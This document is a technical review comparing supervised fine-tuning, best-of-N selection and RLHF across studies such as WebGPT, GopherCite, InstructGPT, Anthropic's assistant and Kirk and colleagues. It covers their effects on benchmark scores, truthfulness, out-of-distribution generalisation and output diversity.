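| Paraphrase in TriviaQA's training set | 75.9% | 86.3% |
| Neither question nor answer in the training set | 39.0% | 52.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13 points on the questions with no overlap and by 10 on the repeated ones, so the gap between them narrowed slightly. The model had no preference training. It had only imitated people using a browser, including in 143 TriviaQA demonstrations. When a system can search, part of what looks like robustness comes from the web, so none of these results applies directly to closed-book question answering.

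### GopherCite: one answer, one quotation

GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), sends the user's question to Google Search unchanged rather than browsing. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, then reads the resulting pages and writes an answer followed by a page title and a quotation. The software can ensure that the quotation is verbatim by blocking every token that would depart from the source text.

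Raters judged each response on two criteria. It was "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They saw the page title and the quotation but not the web address, and were told not to look anything up. Menick and colleagues count a response as high-quality if it meets both criteria.

The SFT stage already used these ratings. The team gave Gopher a few examples, had it generate tens of thousands of answers, and asked raters which were plausible and supported. SFT then trained the model on about 5,000 answers that were both. This resembles rejection fine-tuning, with human judgement in place of a known correct answer. The comparisons between SFT and later stages therefore don't measure what human feedback had already contributed to the SFT model.

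The reward model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher trained on about 33,000 comparisons. Most came from raters, but the team built nearly 6,000 automatically from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For reinforcement learning, they used A2C (advantage actor-critic) with a KL penalty. Like PPO, A2C learns a value function. For best-of-N, which the paper calls reranking, the system cycled through up to ten search results and showed the model one page per sample.

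### How much came from selection, and how much from training the policy

The table gives the share of responses that raters found both plausible and supported. The team tested 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5.

| System | Natural Questions subset | ELI5 subset |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT with best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
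| Reinforcement learning with best-of-N | 74.8% (N = 64) | 66.9% (N = 16) |

Best-of-64 selection alone raised the SFT model's score by 30 points on Natural Questions and 21 on ELI5. Reinforcement learning alone raised it by 10 points on each. As in WebGPT, the gain from reinforcement learning was between a third and a half of the gain from selection.

With selection already in place, adding reinforcement learning lowered the score by 5 points on Natural Questions (6 of 115 questions) and raised it by 9 on ELI5 (11 of 121). If the scores are treated as independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 5.5 and 6 points, so neither difference is strong evidence of an effect. The gains from selection, by contrast, are three to five times their standard errors. On ELI5, though, the reinforcement-learning model beat SFT at every number of samples the team tried, which makes a real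 benefit there more likely.

Reinforcement learning looks less favourable on ELI5 when the model's answers are compared with human answers. With best-of-64, raters preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for SFT. On Natural Questions, they preferred its answers to the dataset's own answers and evidence 44.1% of the time, compared with 49.5% for SFT.

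Menick and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker result on Natural Questions. Reinforcement learning made the samples less diverse, so there was less to gain from picking the best of many. The training also used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, which may have tuned the model towards long explanations. Neither explanation fits all the results. A loss of diversity should have hurt ELI5 as well. If the training mix were the cause, single answers should have improved less on Natural Questions than on ELI5, but they improved by the same amount. With so few questions, the difference between the two sets could be noise.

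These results separate the effect of human feedback from that of reinforcement learning. On familiar kinds of question, a reward model trained on human preferences produced a large improvement without reinforcement learning or any other update to the policy. Nakano and colleagues did find reinforcement learning useful when there is too little computation to generate many answers to each question.

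Selection also had an advantage that it would not have in a closed-book test, where the model answers from memory: the reward model could choose between sources as well as between answers. A single GopherCite answer depends on which pages the model is given, while best-of-64 can generate an answer from each search result and keep the one with the most convincing quotation. WebGPT's best-of-64 could similarly choose among 64 browsing sessions.

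The small question sets are also unrepresentative of the datasets they came from. For Natural Questions, the team removed every question whose wording, answer or source page appeared in the training set. This is stricter than most tests and rules out the simplest kinds of memorisation. But raters could skip questions, and the team kept only the 115 of 307 questions that had a rating for every system. This may have favoured clearer questions.

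Menick and colleagues kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer included a link and was neither very short nor very long. They acknowledge that such questions tend to be better posed and easier to answer with evidence. GopherCite would therefore probably score below 67% on ELI5 as a whole.

### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also use the reward model's score to decline questions, replying "I don't know" if its best response scores below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were plausible and supported, up from 80% and 67% when it answered every question. The reward model's score was a better guide to which questions to skip than the probability that either the SFT or the reinforcement-learning model assigned to its own answer.

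Abstaining removes good answers as well as bad ones. When the system answers 70% of the Natural Questions subset and 90% of those answers are good, it gives a good answer to 63% of all questions, compared with 80% when it attempts everything. Bad answers fall from 20% to 7%. Abstaining therefore loses 17 good answers per hundred questions to avoid 13 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good. The trade-off is better on ELI5, where abstaining loses about 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones.

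### Supported answers that are false

In *GopherCite*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) write that participants found it answered fact-seeking questions "correctly" about 80% of the time. But raters judged whether a quotation supported the answer, not whether the answer was true, and a quotation can support a false answer. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving, one of the project's supervisors, said he did not think the team had computed a good estimate of how often this happened, though he believed it was quite infrequent. Raters also rejected some correct answers, accepting the answers and evidence that come with Natural Questions only 83.5% of the time.

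On TruthfulQA, supported and true came apart. Menick and colleagues tested the SFT model with best-of-16 and had people rate the same answers in two ways:

| System | Plausible and supported | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher with a question-answering prompt | not applicable | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite (SFT with best-of-16) | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

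GopherCite was truthful less often than the model it started from, partly because it almost never declined to give an informative answer. On the combined measure the two were about equal. Since 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported but only 22.4% were truthful, at least 36.9% of its answers, or more than three-fifths of the supported ones, were supported but not truthful. If Irving is right that such cases were rare on Natural Questions and ELI5, the raters' criterion was a good proxy for truth on familiar questions but not on these.

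When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers were not literally true, but their instructions did not cover fiction, satire or advertising.

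Clearer instructions would help, but Menick and colleagues identify a deeper problem with requiring answers to be supported by quotes. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so GopherCite has little to quote in support of the true answer. Some pages do debunk the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and GopherCite could find one and answer correctly. Allowing it to abstain would probably not have prevented the Red Bull answer either, because the reward model learned from the same kind of judgement that marked that answer as supported.

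Irving told Filan that a single quotation was never meant to be enough. The plan was to add more quotations and let an opposing model respond with others. Nakano and colleagues similarly worried that rewarding WebGPT's answers for convincing references could lead the model to choose references selectively.

Nakano and colleagues tested only SFT with best-of-N on TruthfulQA, as did Menick and colleagues. Neither team tested its reinforcement-learning model or SFT without selection. Both teams compared training stages only on familiar kinds of question, so their results cannot show whether reinforcement learning would have made either system more or less robust to unfamiliar questions than SFT did.

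On TruthfulQA, 54% of WebGPT's answers were true and informative, compared with 22% of GopherCite's, although both systems used SFT and best-of-N. Their base models, search procedures and number of samples all differed, so no single cause stands out. What the raters were told to reward probably contributed to the gap. WebGPT's contractors rated how trustworthy each reference was before they judged the answer. GopherCite's raters could not see which website a quotation came from, and for their main task they were told to assume that Wikipedia, the supposed source of every quotation, was always correct.

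## Standard question benchmarks before and after the RLHF stage

Developers train general assistants on many kinds of requests, such as drafting letters and summarising articles. The questions in TruthfulQA and reading-comprehension benchmarks come from sources outside that training, so these benchmarks are shifted sets. Comparing scores before and after the RLHF stage shows whether RLHF raises the absolute score on unfamiliar questions, but not whether it shrinks the generalisation gap, because developers usually measure performance on familiar requests by human preference and performance on benchmarks by accuracy or word overlap.

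### InstructGPT: more truthful, but worse at questions about a passage

InstructGPT's training prompts came mostly from people using OpenAI's models through its API. Nearly half asked the model to generate text, 12% were open questions, and under 3% were questions about a supplied text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives benchmark scores for GPT-3, the SFT model, a PPO model, and a second PPO model also trained on ordinary pretraining text. OpenAI called the last one InstructGPT.

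Three of the benchmarks supply a passage with each question. SQuADv2 uses Wikipedia passages and includes some questions that the passage doesn't answer. QuAC has a series of linked questions about one text, and DROP has questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models. TruthfulQA scores are percentages of answers, and the rest are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer. "With examples" means the prompt also contained a few other passages with questions and answers.

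| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
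| QuAC, with examples | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |

On TruthfulQA, SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, but many of those answers were uninformative. SFT hardly changed the share of answers that were both true and informative, which PPO then raised from 27% to 75%. Across three model sizes with three prompts each, PPO beat SFT on this combined measure in eight of nine cases. Some TruthfulQA questions had been filtered against GPT-3, but this explains little of the PPO models' lead over GPT-3, which was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the unfiltered questions.

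The size of the gain is less certain. The TruthfulQA scores in the table come from judge models, and the paper describes the improvement in human ratings as "small but significant". Its introduction says that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the ratio in the table is 2.7. The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. When the PPO model was instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, 94% of its answers were true, but only 59% were both true and informative.

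InstructGPT also failed on some unfamiliar questions that TruthfulQA does not cover. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The InstructGPT team suspects that the training data contained few questions with false premises and that the model did not generalise well to them.

PPO lowered scores on the passage-based sets. With examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored 8 to 14 points below the SFT model on all three. SFT had changed scores little in that setting, lowering SQuADv2 by 4 points and raising the other two slightly. So for the largest model, the RLHF stage made answers to this kind of unfamiliar question worse, at least as measured by F1.

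F1 is a poor measure of a chatty model, though. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "It was the group aged 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its seven scored words are in the reference, so its F1 is 60 instead of 100. The InstructGPT team told its labellers to reward epistemic humility, and suspects that this is why the model sometimes hedges on simple questions. Hedging can keep an answer true on TruthfulQA, but the extra words can lower its score on benchmarks that use F1.

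Examples in the prompt show the model how short its answers should be, so comparing scores with and without them gives some idea of how much of the loss is due to format. On DROP, SFT lowered the model's score by 12 points without examples but didn't lower it with them, so the SFT model could probably still do the task but answered in the wrong style. The PPO model remained 7 to 18 points below GPT-3 even with examples. Either PPO damaged the underlying skill or it made the model less likely to copy the format of the examples, and the scores don't show which.

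The drop in scores was also much larger in the largest model. At 1.3 billion parameters, the PPO model beat the SFT model on SQuADv2 by 8 points without examples in the prompt and by 1 point with them. At 175 billion, it scored 14 points lower than the SFT model in both settings, and it scored lower than the 6-billion-parameter PPO model on SQuADv2 and QuAC. This could be a tuning problem. Because of the cost, the team tried only two learning rates at 175 billion parameters, and it trained the largest policy against a reward model with only 6 billion.

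### The alignment tax, and how pretraining text reduced it

The InstructGPT team calls these losses an alignment tax because training the model to do what people want made it worse at other useful tasks. The team worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to deploy more capable models without such training.

The remedy was to keep some pretraining going during reinforcement learning. Alongside each PPO update, the team also trained the model to predict ordinary pretraining text. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward with its KL penalty, the combined objective is

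$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets how much the second term counts. The team used $\gamma = 27.8$ at all three sizes. The extra text doubled the training time.

Strengthening the KL penalty, which also limits the model's drift, never fully restored scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. The team tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising the penalty to 100 times its default strength and measuring the distance from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model. The likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, whereas pretraining text covers a much wider range of inputs.

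When pretraining text was mixed into its RLHF training and its prompts included examples, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2, scored slightly higher on QuAC and scored 2 points lower on DROP. It scored 4 points higher than the SFT model on SQuADv2 and about 2 points lower on both QuAC and DROP. RLHF therefore gave it almost no advantage over the SFT model on these passage-based questions, although labellers preferred its answers 73% of the time on the more familiar prompts from API customers.

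The remedy also reversed part of the gain in truthfulness. The share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA fell from 75% to 69% at 175 billion parameters, and from 52% to 29% at 1.3 billion, barely above the SFT model's 27%. This may be because pretraining text moves a model back towards what people commonly write, and TruthfulQA asks about things that people commonly get wrong.

Comparing the SFT and PPO columns doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because PPO didn't start from the SFT model in the table. The team trained that SFT model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, but started PPO from a model trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. This lighter fine-tuning could explain why the smallest PPO model beat the SFT model on SQuADv2. If the starting model was better at these benchmarks than the SFT model, reinforcement learning may also have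 lowered scores at 175 billion parameters by more than the table suggests.

### Anthropic's assistant: gains on almost everything except trivia

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic reported nearly the opposite. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) claim in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this training "improves performance on almost all NLP evaluations", and they did not mix in pretraining text to protect the scores. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the models and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

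Whether RLHF raises benchmark scores depends on model size. Bai and colleagues tested models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), ARC (school science questions) and TriviaQA. Without examples in the prompt, RLHF raised the average score of the two largest models and lowered that of the small ones, a drop the paper describes as severe alignment taxes. One possible reason is that the crowdworkers had mostly talked to 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference data covered the kind of answers that large models give. The prompt format probably also exaggerated the difference, because multiple-choice prompts listed the options, which Bai and colleagues found tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

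When the prompt included examples, RLHF made no overall difference to the large models' performance. The gain without examples may therefore come mostly from understanding what the question asks for, which an ordinary language model can learn just as well from a few examples. Programming tests support this explanation. RLHF improved the large models' Python code, but adding a couple of worked examples to the prompt improved the original code model's output slightly more. Bai and colleagues describe the gains from RLHF on their evaluations as modest.

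The large RLHF models scored below the original language models only on TriviaQA. This result matters more for closed-book question answering than one exception in seven suggests, because TriviaQA was the only benchmark that asked for a fact from memory without offering options. Most of the others ask the model to choose an option or complete a text. RLHF may have made the models worse at recalling facts, or only worse at giving them in the expected form. Bai and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs, so all the valid answers to a rigidly formatted test may become unlikely.

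RLHF improved the large models' accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with model size. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest reply. The researchers think these instructions contributed to the improvement, but they did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

The benchmarks compare the RLHF models with plain language models. This comparison shows whether preference training damaged what the model had learned in pretraining, but not whether SFT on the same conversations would have done better or worse. The RLHF models went through no SFT on human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning started from a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers came before every request.

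### Similar preference data, lower truthfulness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, did include an SFT stage. They took three models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-7B, and trained them on about 100,000 comparisons that Anthropic had released. In the SFT stage, each model learned to reproduce the preferred replies. They then trained two further versions of each SFT model, one with PPO and one with DPO. The PPO rewards came from a public reward model that agreed with the human choice in 69% of unseen pairs.

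Each model had to pick the correct answer to each TruthfulQA question from four or five options. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the four models and both methods, and most of the fall happened during SFT. The RLHF stage, whether PPO or DPO, did not undo it.

The 25% fall is almost certainly relative, since the paper also reports a 150% rise in a bias score that only ranges from 0 to 1. Random guessing gets 20% to 25% of questions right on a test with four or five options. A model that started at 30% would fall to 22.5%, which is no better than chance. Models of this size have little knowledge of TruthfulQA's topics to begin with, so the training may have weakened their ability to choose between listed options more than it taught them falsehoods.

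Li and colleagues attribute the change to the training data. They use influence functions, which estimate how giving more weight to one training example would change a model's loss on the test questions. They average these estimates to score how much each training stage's examples contributed to the observed change. For PPO, they had to calculate influence on the reward model, because the method does not apply directly to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The scores can help find suspicious examples, but they only attribute an existing change to the examples used, so they can't show that other preference data would have avoided it. A direct test would repeat the training with a different preference dataset, and Li and colleagues used only one.

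The data probably can't be the whole explanation, because Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained on conversations from the same project and TruthfulQA accuracy rose in their large models. Model size and the use of preferred replies in SFT look more important. Li and colleagues' largest model had 7 billion parameters, whereas Anthropic's improvement appeared only in large models and grew with size. Li and colleagues also used the preferred replies as text to imitate, and this step did most of the harm. A language model wrote those replies, and even a preferred one may be wrong. A reward model can learn from comparing two poor replies, but SFT trains the model to copy the preferred reply's mistakes.

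Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier research found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. Anthropic's results are evidence against that expectation for TruthfulQA.

### A 2026 pipeline

The 2022 results, including the size of InstructGPT's alignment tax, are poor evidence of how RLHF affects current models. GPT-3 and its contemporaries were far weaker than today's models and had been through much less fine-tuning, and developers have since changed almost every part of the process.

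*Rufus-Air*, a more recent open recipe from Amazon, starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. The model goes through SFT on 9 million examples, then six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and finally RLHF. The RLHF stage uses GRPO, with scores from an open reward model and a penalty for excessive length. Its prompts come from the same Anthropic project as Li and colleagues' data, but the Amazon team discarded the replies.

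| Benchmark | What it tests | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Win rate on difficult open-ended requests | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | Win rate on creative requests | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| BrowseComp | Facts that take long web searches to find | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| Seal-0 | Factual questions with conflicting search results | 54.0 | 51.4 |
| HLE-Verified | Expert-level academic questions | 51.1 | 51.1 |
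| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 90.0 | 90.0 |

RLHF improved the model's results on open-ended questions, where a judge model compared answers, but scores on benchmarks with known answers stayed about the same. The 2.6-point drop on Seal-0 is probably noise, because two evaluations of the finished model on IFBench differed by more than that (80.7 and 76.9). The model could search the web on BrowseComp, Seal-0 and HLE-Verified, so these results don't show how RLHF affected its ability to recall facts.

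GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is the only knowledge test in the recipe that doesn't use search. Scores on it rose by 5.3 points during the reasoning stage, which used a correctness reward. The finished model scored about 2 points higher still, but four stages separate the two measurements, so that gain can't be attributed to RLHF.

The scores stayed flat partly because of how the team selected prompts. When it trained on all of the Anthropic prompts, coding and instruction following got noticeably worse. For the final run, it removed the roughly one-third of those prompts whose original replies were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate. Prompts from HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, made scientific reasoning and instruction following worse, apparently because the reward model could not reliably score answers to them. With different prompts, the same stage could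 easily have produced an alignment tax.

### Why the results point in different directions

OpenAI and Anthropic got different results partly because they used different benchmarks. Anthropic's seven did not include SQuADv2, DROP or QuAC. But the results also conflicted on HellaSwag, which both teams used and which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. RLHF improved the scores of Anthropic's large models but lowered OpenAI's. Without examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 78.1%, and the PPO model whose RLHF stage included no pretraining text scored 74.3%.

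The SFT scores help explain this. OpenAI's SFT model had already fallen to 75.3%, so nearly three-quarters of the 3.8-point drop was present before reinforcement learning. With examples in the prompt, SFT lowered the score by 5 points, and the PPO model scored almost 2 points higher than the SFT model. Anthropic had no demonstration stage, so its models could not lose points this way. If we compare only a plain language model with a finished assistant, we can therefore mistake a loss from SFT for an effect of RLHF, as we would have in Li and colleagues' experiments.

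The way a test collects answers can also change whether RLHF appears to raise or lower scores. For multiple-choice questions, OpenAI counted the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer, whereas Anthropic listed the options in the prompt. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT wrote its own answers, as RLHF had trained it to do, while Li and colleagues asked small models to choose from a list. A model can get better at writing true sentences and worse at picking from options, so measured truthfulness can rise in one study and fall in another without contradiction.

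The training prompts also matter, as much for SFT as for RLHF. The InstructGPT team fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks written as instructions. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred these models' answers to those of the ordinary SFT model less than 30% of the time. Supervised training on benchmark-style tasks carried over poorly to customers' requests, as did PPO on customers' requests to benchmark questions about passages. Neither method made a model robust to a large change in the kind of task. OpenAI avoided most of the loss on passage-based questions by adding broader text to the training, not by changing the reward.

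## The 2023 study that compared all three stages on shifted inputs

Unlike the developers of InstructGPT and later assistants, Kirk and colleagues scored familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the same way. They compared SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF versions of Meta's LLaMA 7B on held-out inputs and on three shifted sets. RLHF scored higher than SFT on every set, but its drop from held-out to shifted inputs was clearly smaller than SFT's on only one of the three shifted sets.

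### Two tasks and three shifts

One task was summarising Reddit posts. The training data came from TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a collection of posts whose authors had added short summaries. SFT used 116,722 of these posts with their summaries, and the reward model learned from 92,858 human comparisons. PPO then used the same posts as SFT, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. For the shifted set, the models summarised news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. To save computation, Kirk and colleagues froze the first 80% of each model's layers and trained only the rest.

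For the other task, following instructions, the study used existing models from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for studying methods that learn from human feedback. Those models had learned from instructions that a language model wrote after seeing some examples, a procedure called Self-Instruct. The held-out set contains more instructions of this kind.

The study used two shifted sets of instructions. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions gathered from several other test sets. Kirk and colleagues made the other set, Sequential Instructions, by asking OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for tasks with several connected steps. In one task, the model must explain the renormalisation group in simple words, describe three of its uses in theoretical physics, and discuss how it relates to scaling laws.

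Given each input, GPT-4 compared the model's output with a reference answer and picked the better one. The reference summaries came from the dataset, and text-davinci-003 wrote the reference answers to instructions. The main score is the model's win rate against these references, and the generalisation gap is calculated from it.

### Higher scores, but mostly similar drops

| Shifted set | Ranking by win rate | Generalisation gap |
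|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Best-of-16, then RLHF, then SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, then best-of-16, then SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential Instructions | RLHF, then best-of-16, then SFT | Smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

The rankings were the same on the held-out sets, so RLHF was already better than SFT before the inputs shifted. On CNN/DailyMail and AlpacaEval, it kept its lead but did not extend it. RLHF retained a larger share of its original win rate, but that follows arithmetically from starting higher and dropping by the same amount.

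RLHF lost clearly less performance than SFT only on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow with the size of the shift. They think this could explain why chatbots trained with RLHF work well in practice, since users' requests often differ a lot from the training data.

Kirk and colleagues don't offer their own theory of why this would happen, but they point to a result from imitation learning, where a system learns to act from demonstrations. A system that only copies demonstrations gets no practice in situations the demonstrator never reached. Methods that let the system act and then score its behaviour do include such situations, and they often generalise better. The same could be true of language models, since SFT is a form of copying and RLHF scores the model's own output. Kirk and colleagues did not test this explanation.

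Best-of-16 beat RLHF on summaries but lost to it on instructions. A reward model was enough to get the whole benefit on summaries without reinforcement learning, as it was for WebGPT, but reinforcement learning seems to have added something on instructions. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the results reversed, but they note that the tasks are very different and that the models were not trained identically.

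GPT-4 also compared the models' answers to instructions head to head. The win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 over SFT were both about 3.5% higher on AlpacaEval than on the held-out set. This could be a sign of better generalisation that the gap did not show. Because best-of-16 uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, the reward model alone could account for RLHF's improvement.

The rise is also small for test sets of this size. If GPT-4 judged all 1,033 held-out instructions and all 805 in AlpacaEval, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points. Kirk and colleagues interpret the head-to-head results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their results section, they conclude that RLHF generalises better than SFT even on AlpacaEval. In their discussion, they write that RLHF generalised about as well as SFT or slightly worse under the milder shifts, and they cite head-to-head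 performance as part of the evidence.

### Why best-of-16 lost ground on news articles

A shift can hurt best-of-16 by making the SFT model's candidates worse or by making the reward model worse at choosing among them. If both happened, best-of-16's performance should drop more than the SFT model's. On CNN/DailyMail the two dropped by the same amount, so Kirk and colleagues infer that the whole drop came from the SFT model and that the reward model worked about as well on news as on Reddit posts.

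The reward model's accuracy supports this. It picked the summary that people preferred in 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. The apparent decline is modest, and even an ideal reward model would score lower on news, because people agree with each other less about news summaries (about 66% of the time) than about Reddit summaries (about 70%).

How much lower depends on what causes the disagreement. Suppose each pair has one better summary and every annotator independently picks it with probability $p$. Two annotators then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so $p$ is about 0.82 on Reddit, where agreement is 70%, and about 0.78 on news, where it is 66%. A reward model that always identified the better summary would match a single annotator's choice 82% of the time on Reddit and 78% on news. The actual reward model reached 93% of that ceiling on Reddit and 91% on news. These ceilings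 are rough, but they fit the claim that the reward model lost almost nothing.

This accuracy is a less certain guide to how well the reward model selects among sixteen candidates. It was measured on pairs of summaries that an earlier OpenAI project had collected. In best-of-16, all the candidates come from one SFT model and may differ only slightly, so finding the best could be harder than choosing between two summaries in a typical pair. The equal gaps are more direct evidence, although they depend on GPT-4's judgements.

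### Shifts within the Reddit data

Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, another family of models from Meta, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. This time they divided the Reddit posts in three ways:

- By length, training on posts shorter than 245 words and testing on the longer ones.
- By sentiment, training on the half of the posts that a classifier rated more negative and testing on the other half.
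- By subreddit, training on r/relationships, which supplied about 60% of the posts, and testing on the rest.

The researchers split the human comparisons in the same way, so the reward model had not seen posts of the shifted kind either. RLHF therefore could not benefit from later-stage data that resembled the test set.

At the largest model size, best-of-64 did best on both familiar and shifted posts, followed by RLHF and then SFT. As the models grew, the gap in performance between familiar and shifted posts also shrank more clearly for RLHF than for SFT. Kirk and colleagues think this partly justifies using RLHF on very large models.

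Performance dropped little on the shifted inputs, though, so RLHF had little loss to prevent. Answers were scored by a reward model trained on the full data, and the average gaps for all methods were below about 0.1 points on its scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 0.1-point difference between two answers to the same prompt means the higher-scoring one is preferred 52.5% of the time. For SFT, the sentiment and subreddit splits produced almost no gap, and only the length split was noticeably harder.

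Rewards are only comparable between responses to the same prompt, so even those gaps may partly come from the judge scoring summaries of long posts differently from summaries of short ones. This matters less when comparing methods, because the same offset applies to SFT and RLHF. A more serious problem is that the judge was trained on some of the same comparisons as the reward models used in training. If both learned to overrate some kind of summary, the judge would score RLHF and best-of-64 too highly, because RLHF trains the model to produce such summaries and best-of-64 selects them.

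The trend with model size is also hard to interpret, because the small reward models were little or no better than guessing, which would give 50% accuracy. With most layers frozen, they scored 48% at 125 million parameters, 50% at 350 million and 54% at 1.3 billion. Larger policies had much better reward models, so either the policy's size or the reward model's quality could have reduced the gap.

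### Less varied answers

RLHF made the models' outputs less varied. Kirk and colleagues measured per-input diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary, and across-input diversity, which is how much its answers vary between prompts. Both can be scored by counting distinct word sequences or by comparing the meanings of the outputs with Sentence-BERT, an embedding model. A further measure, based on whether outputs contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference between the LLaMA models.

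For the largest OPT model, per-input diversity fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF by the word-sequence measure, and from 0.45 to 0.06 by the meaning measure. The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary every time for a given input. Across-input diversity stayed at 0.87 and 0.73, respectively.

The LLaMA models did show a small reduction in variety across inputs. Kirk and colleagues present this as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF causes the kind of mode collapse in which a model drifts towards one style whatever the prompt. The result for the largest OPT model suggests this does not always happen. On the word-sequence and meaning measures, best-of-16 kept about as much variety across inputs as SFT, so using a reward model isn't enough to cause the loss.

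Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that a higher penalty generally lowered the win rate and also reduced per-input diversity. A higher penalty keeps the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, so it might have been expected to increase diversity, and they couldn't explain why it didn't. They concluded that adjusting the penalty offers no way to trade some performance for variety.

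SFT can also affect variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures both the spread of a model's next-token predictions and the variety of the texts it generates after each training stage. It reports that SFT and reward-based training affect these two kinds of diversity differently.

When a factual question has one right answer, repeating that answer does no harm. Low variety is a problem when the model's usual answer is wrong and someone samples several answers, hoping that a reward model or a checker will find a better one. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that SFT may be better for this kind of sampling.

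### How well the evidence supports the headline

Kirk and colleagues write in their abstract that RLHF generalises better than SFT to new inputs, particularly as the shift gets larger. In their discussion they are more cautious, and call the results mixed once the measure controls for in-distribution performance. In the slides for their conference presentation of *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, they present the results under the heading "Generalisation: RLHF is better than SFT". On the closing slide they answer the question of which method to use with "It depends!", but this refers to the choice between generalisation and diversity, and they still credit RLHF with strong generalisation.

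Only the results on Sequential Instructions support the claim about larger shifts, and it's debatable whether that set is the largest shift. Kirk and colleagues also describe going from Reddit posts to news articles as a difficult shift, and RLHF had no advantage in the gap there. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) used an embedding model to measure how similar each instruction set is to the SFT training prompts. The similarity was 0.13 for the held-out set, 0.08 for AlpacaEval and 0.15 for Sequential Instructions.

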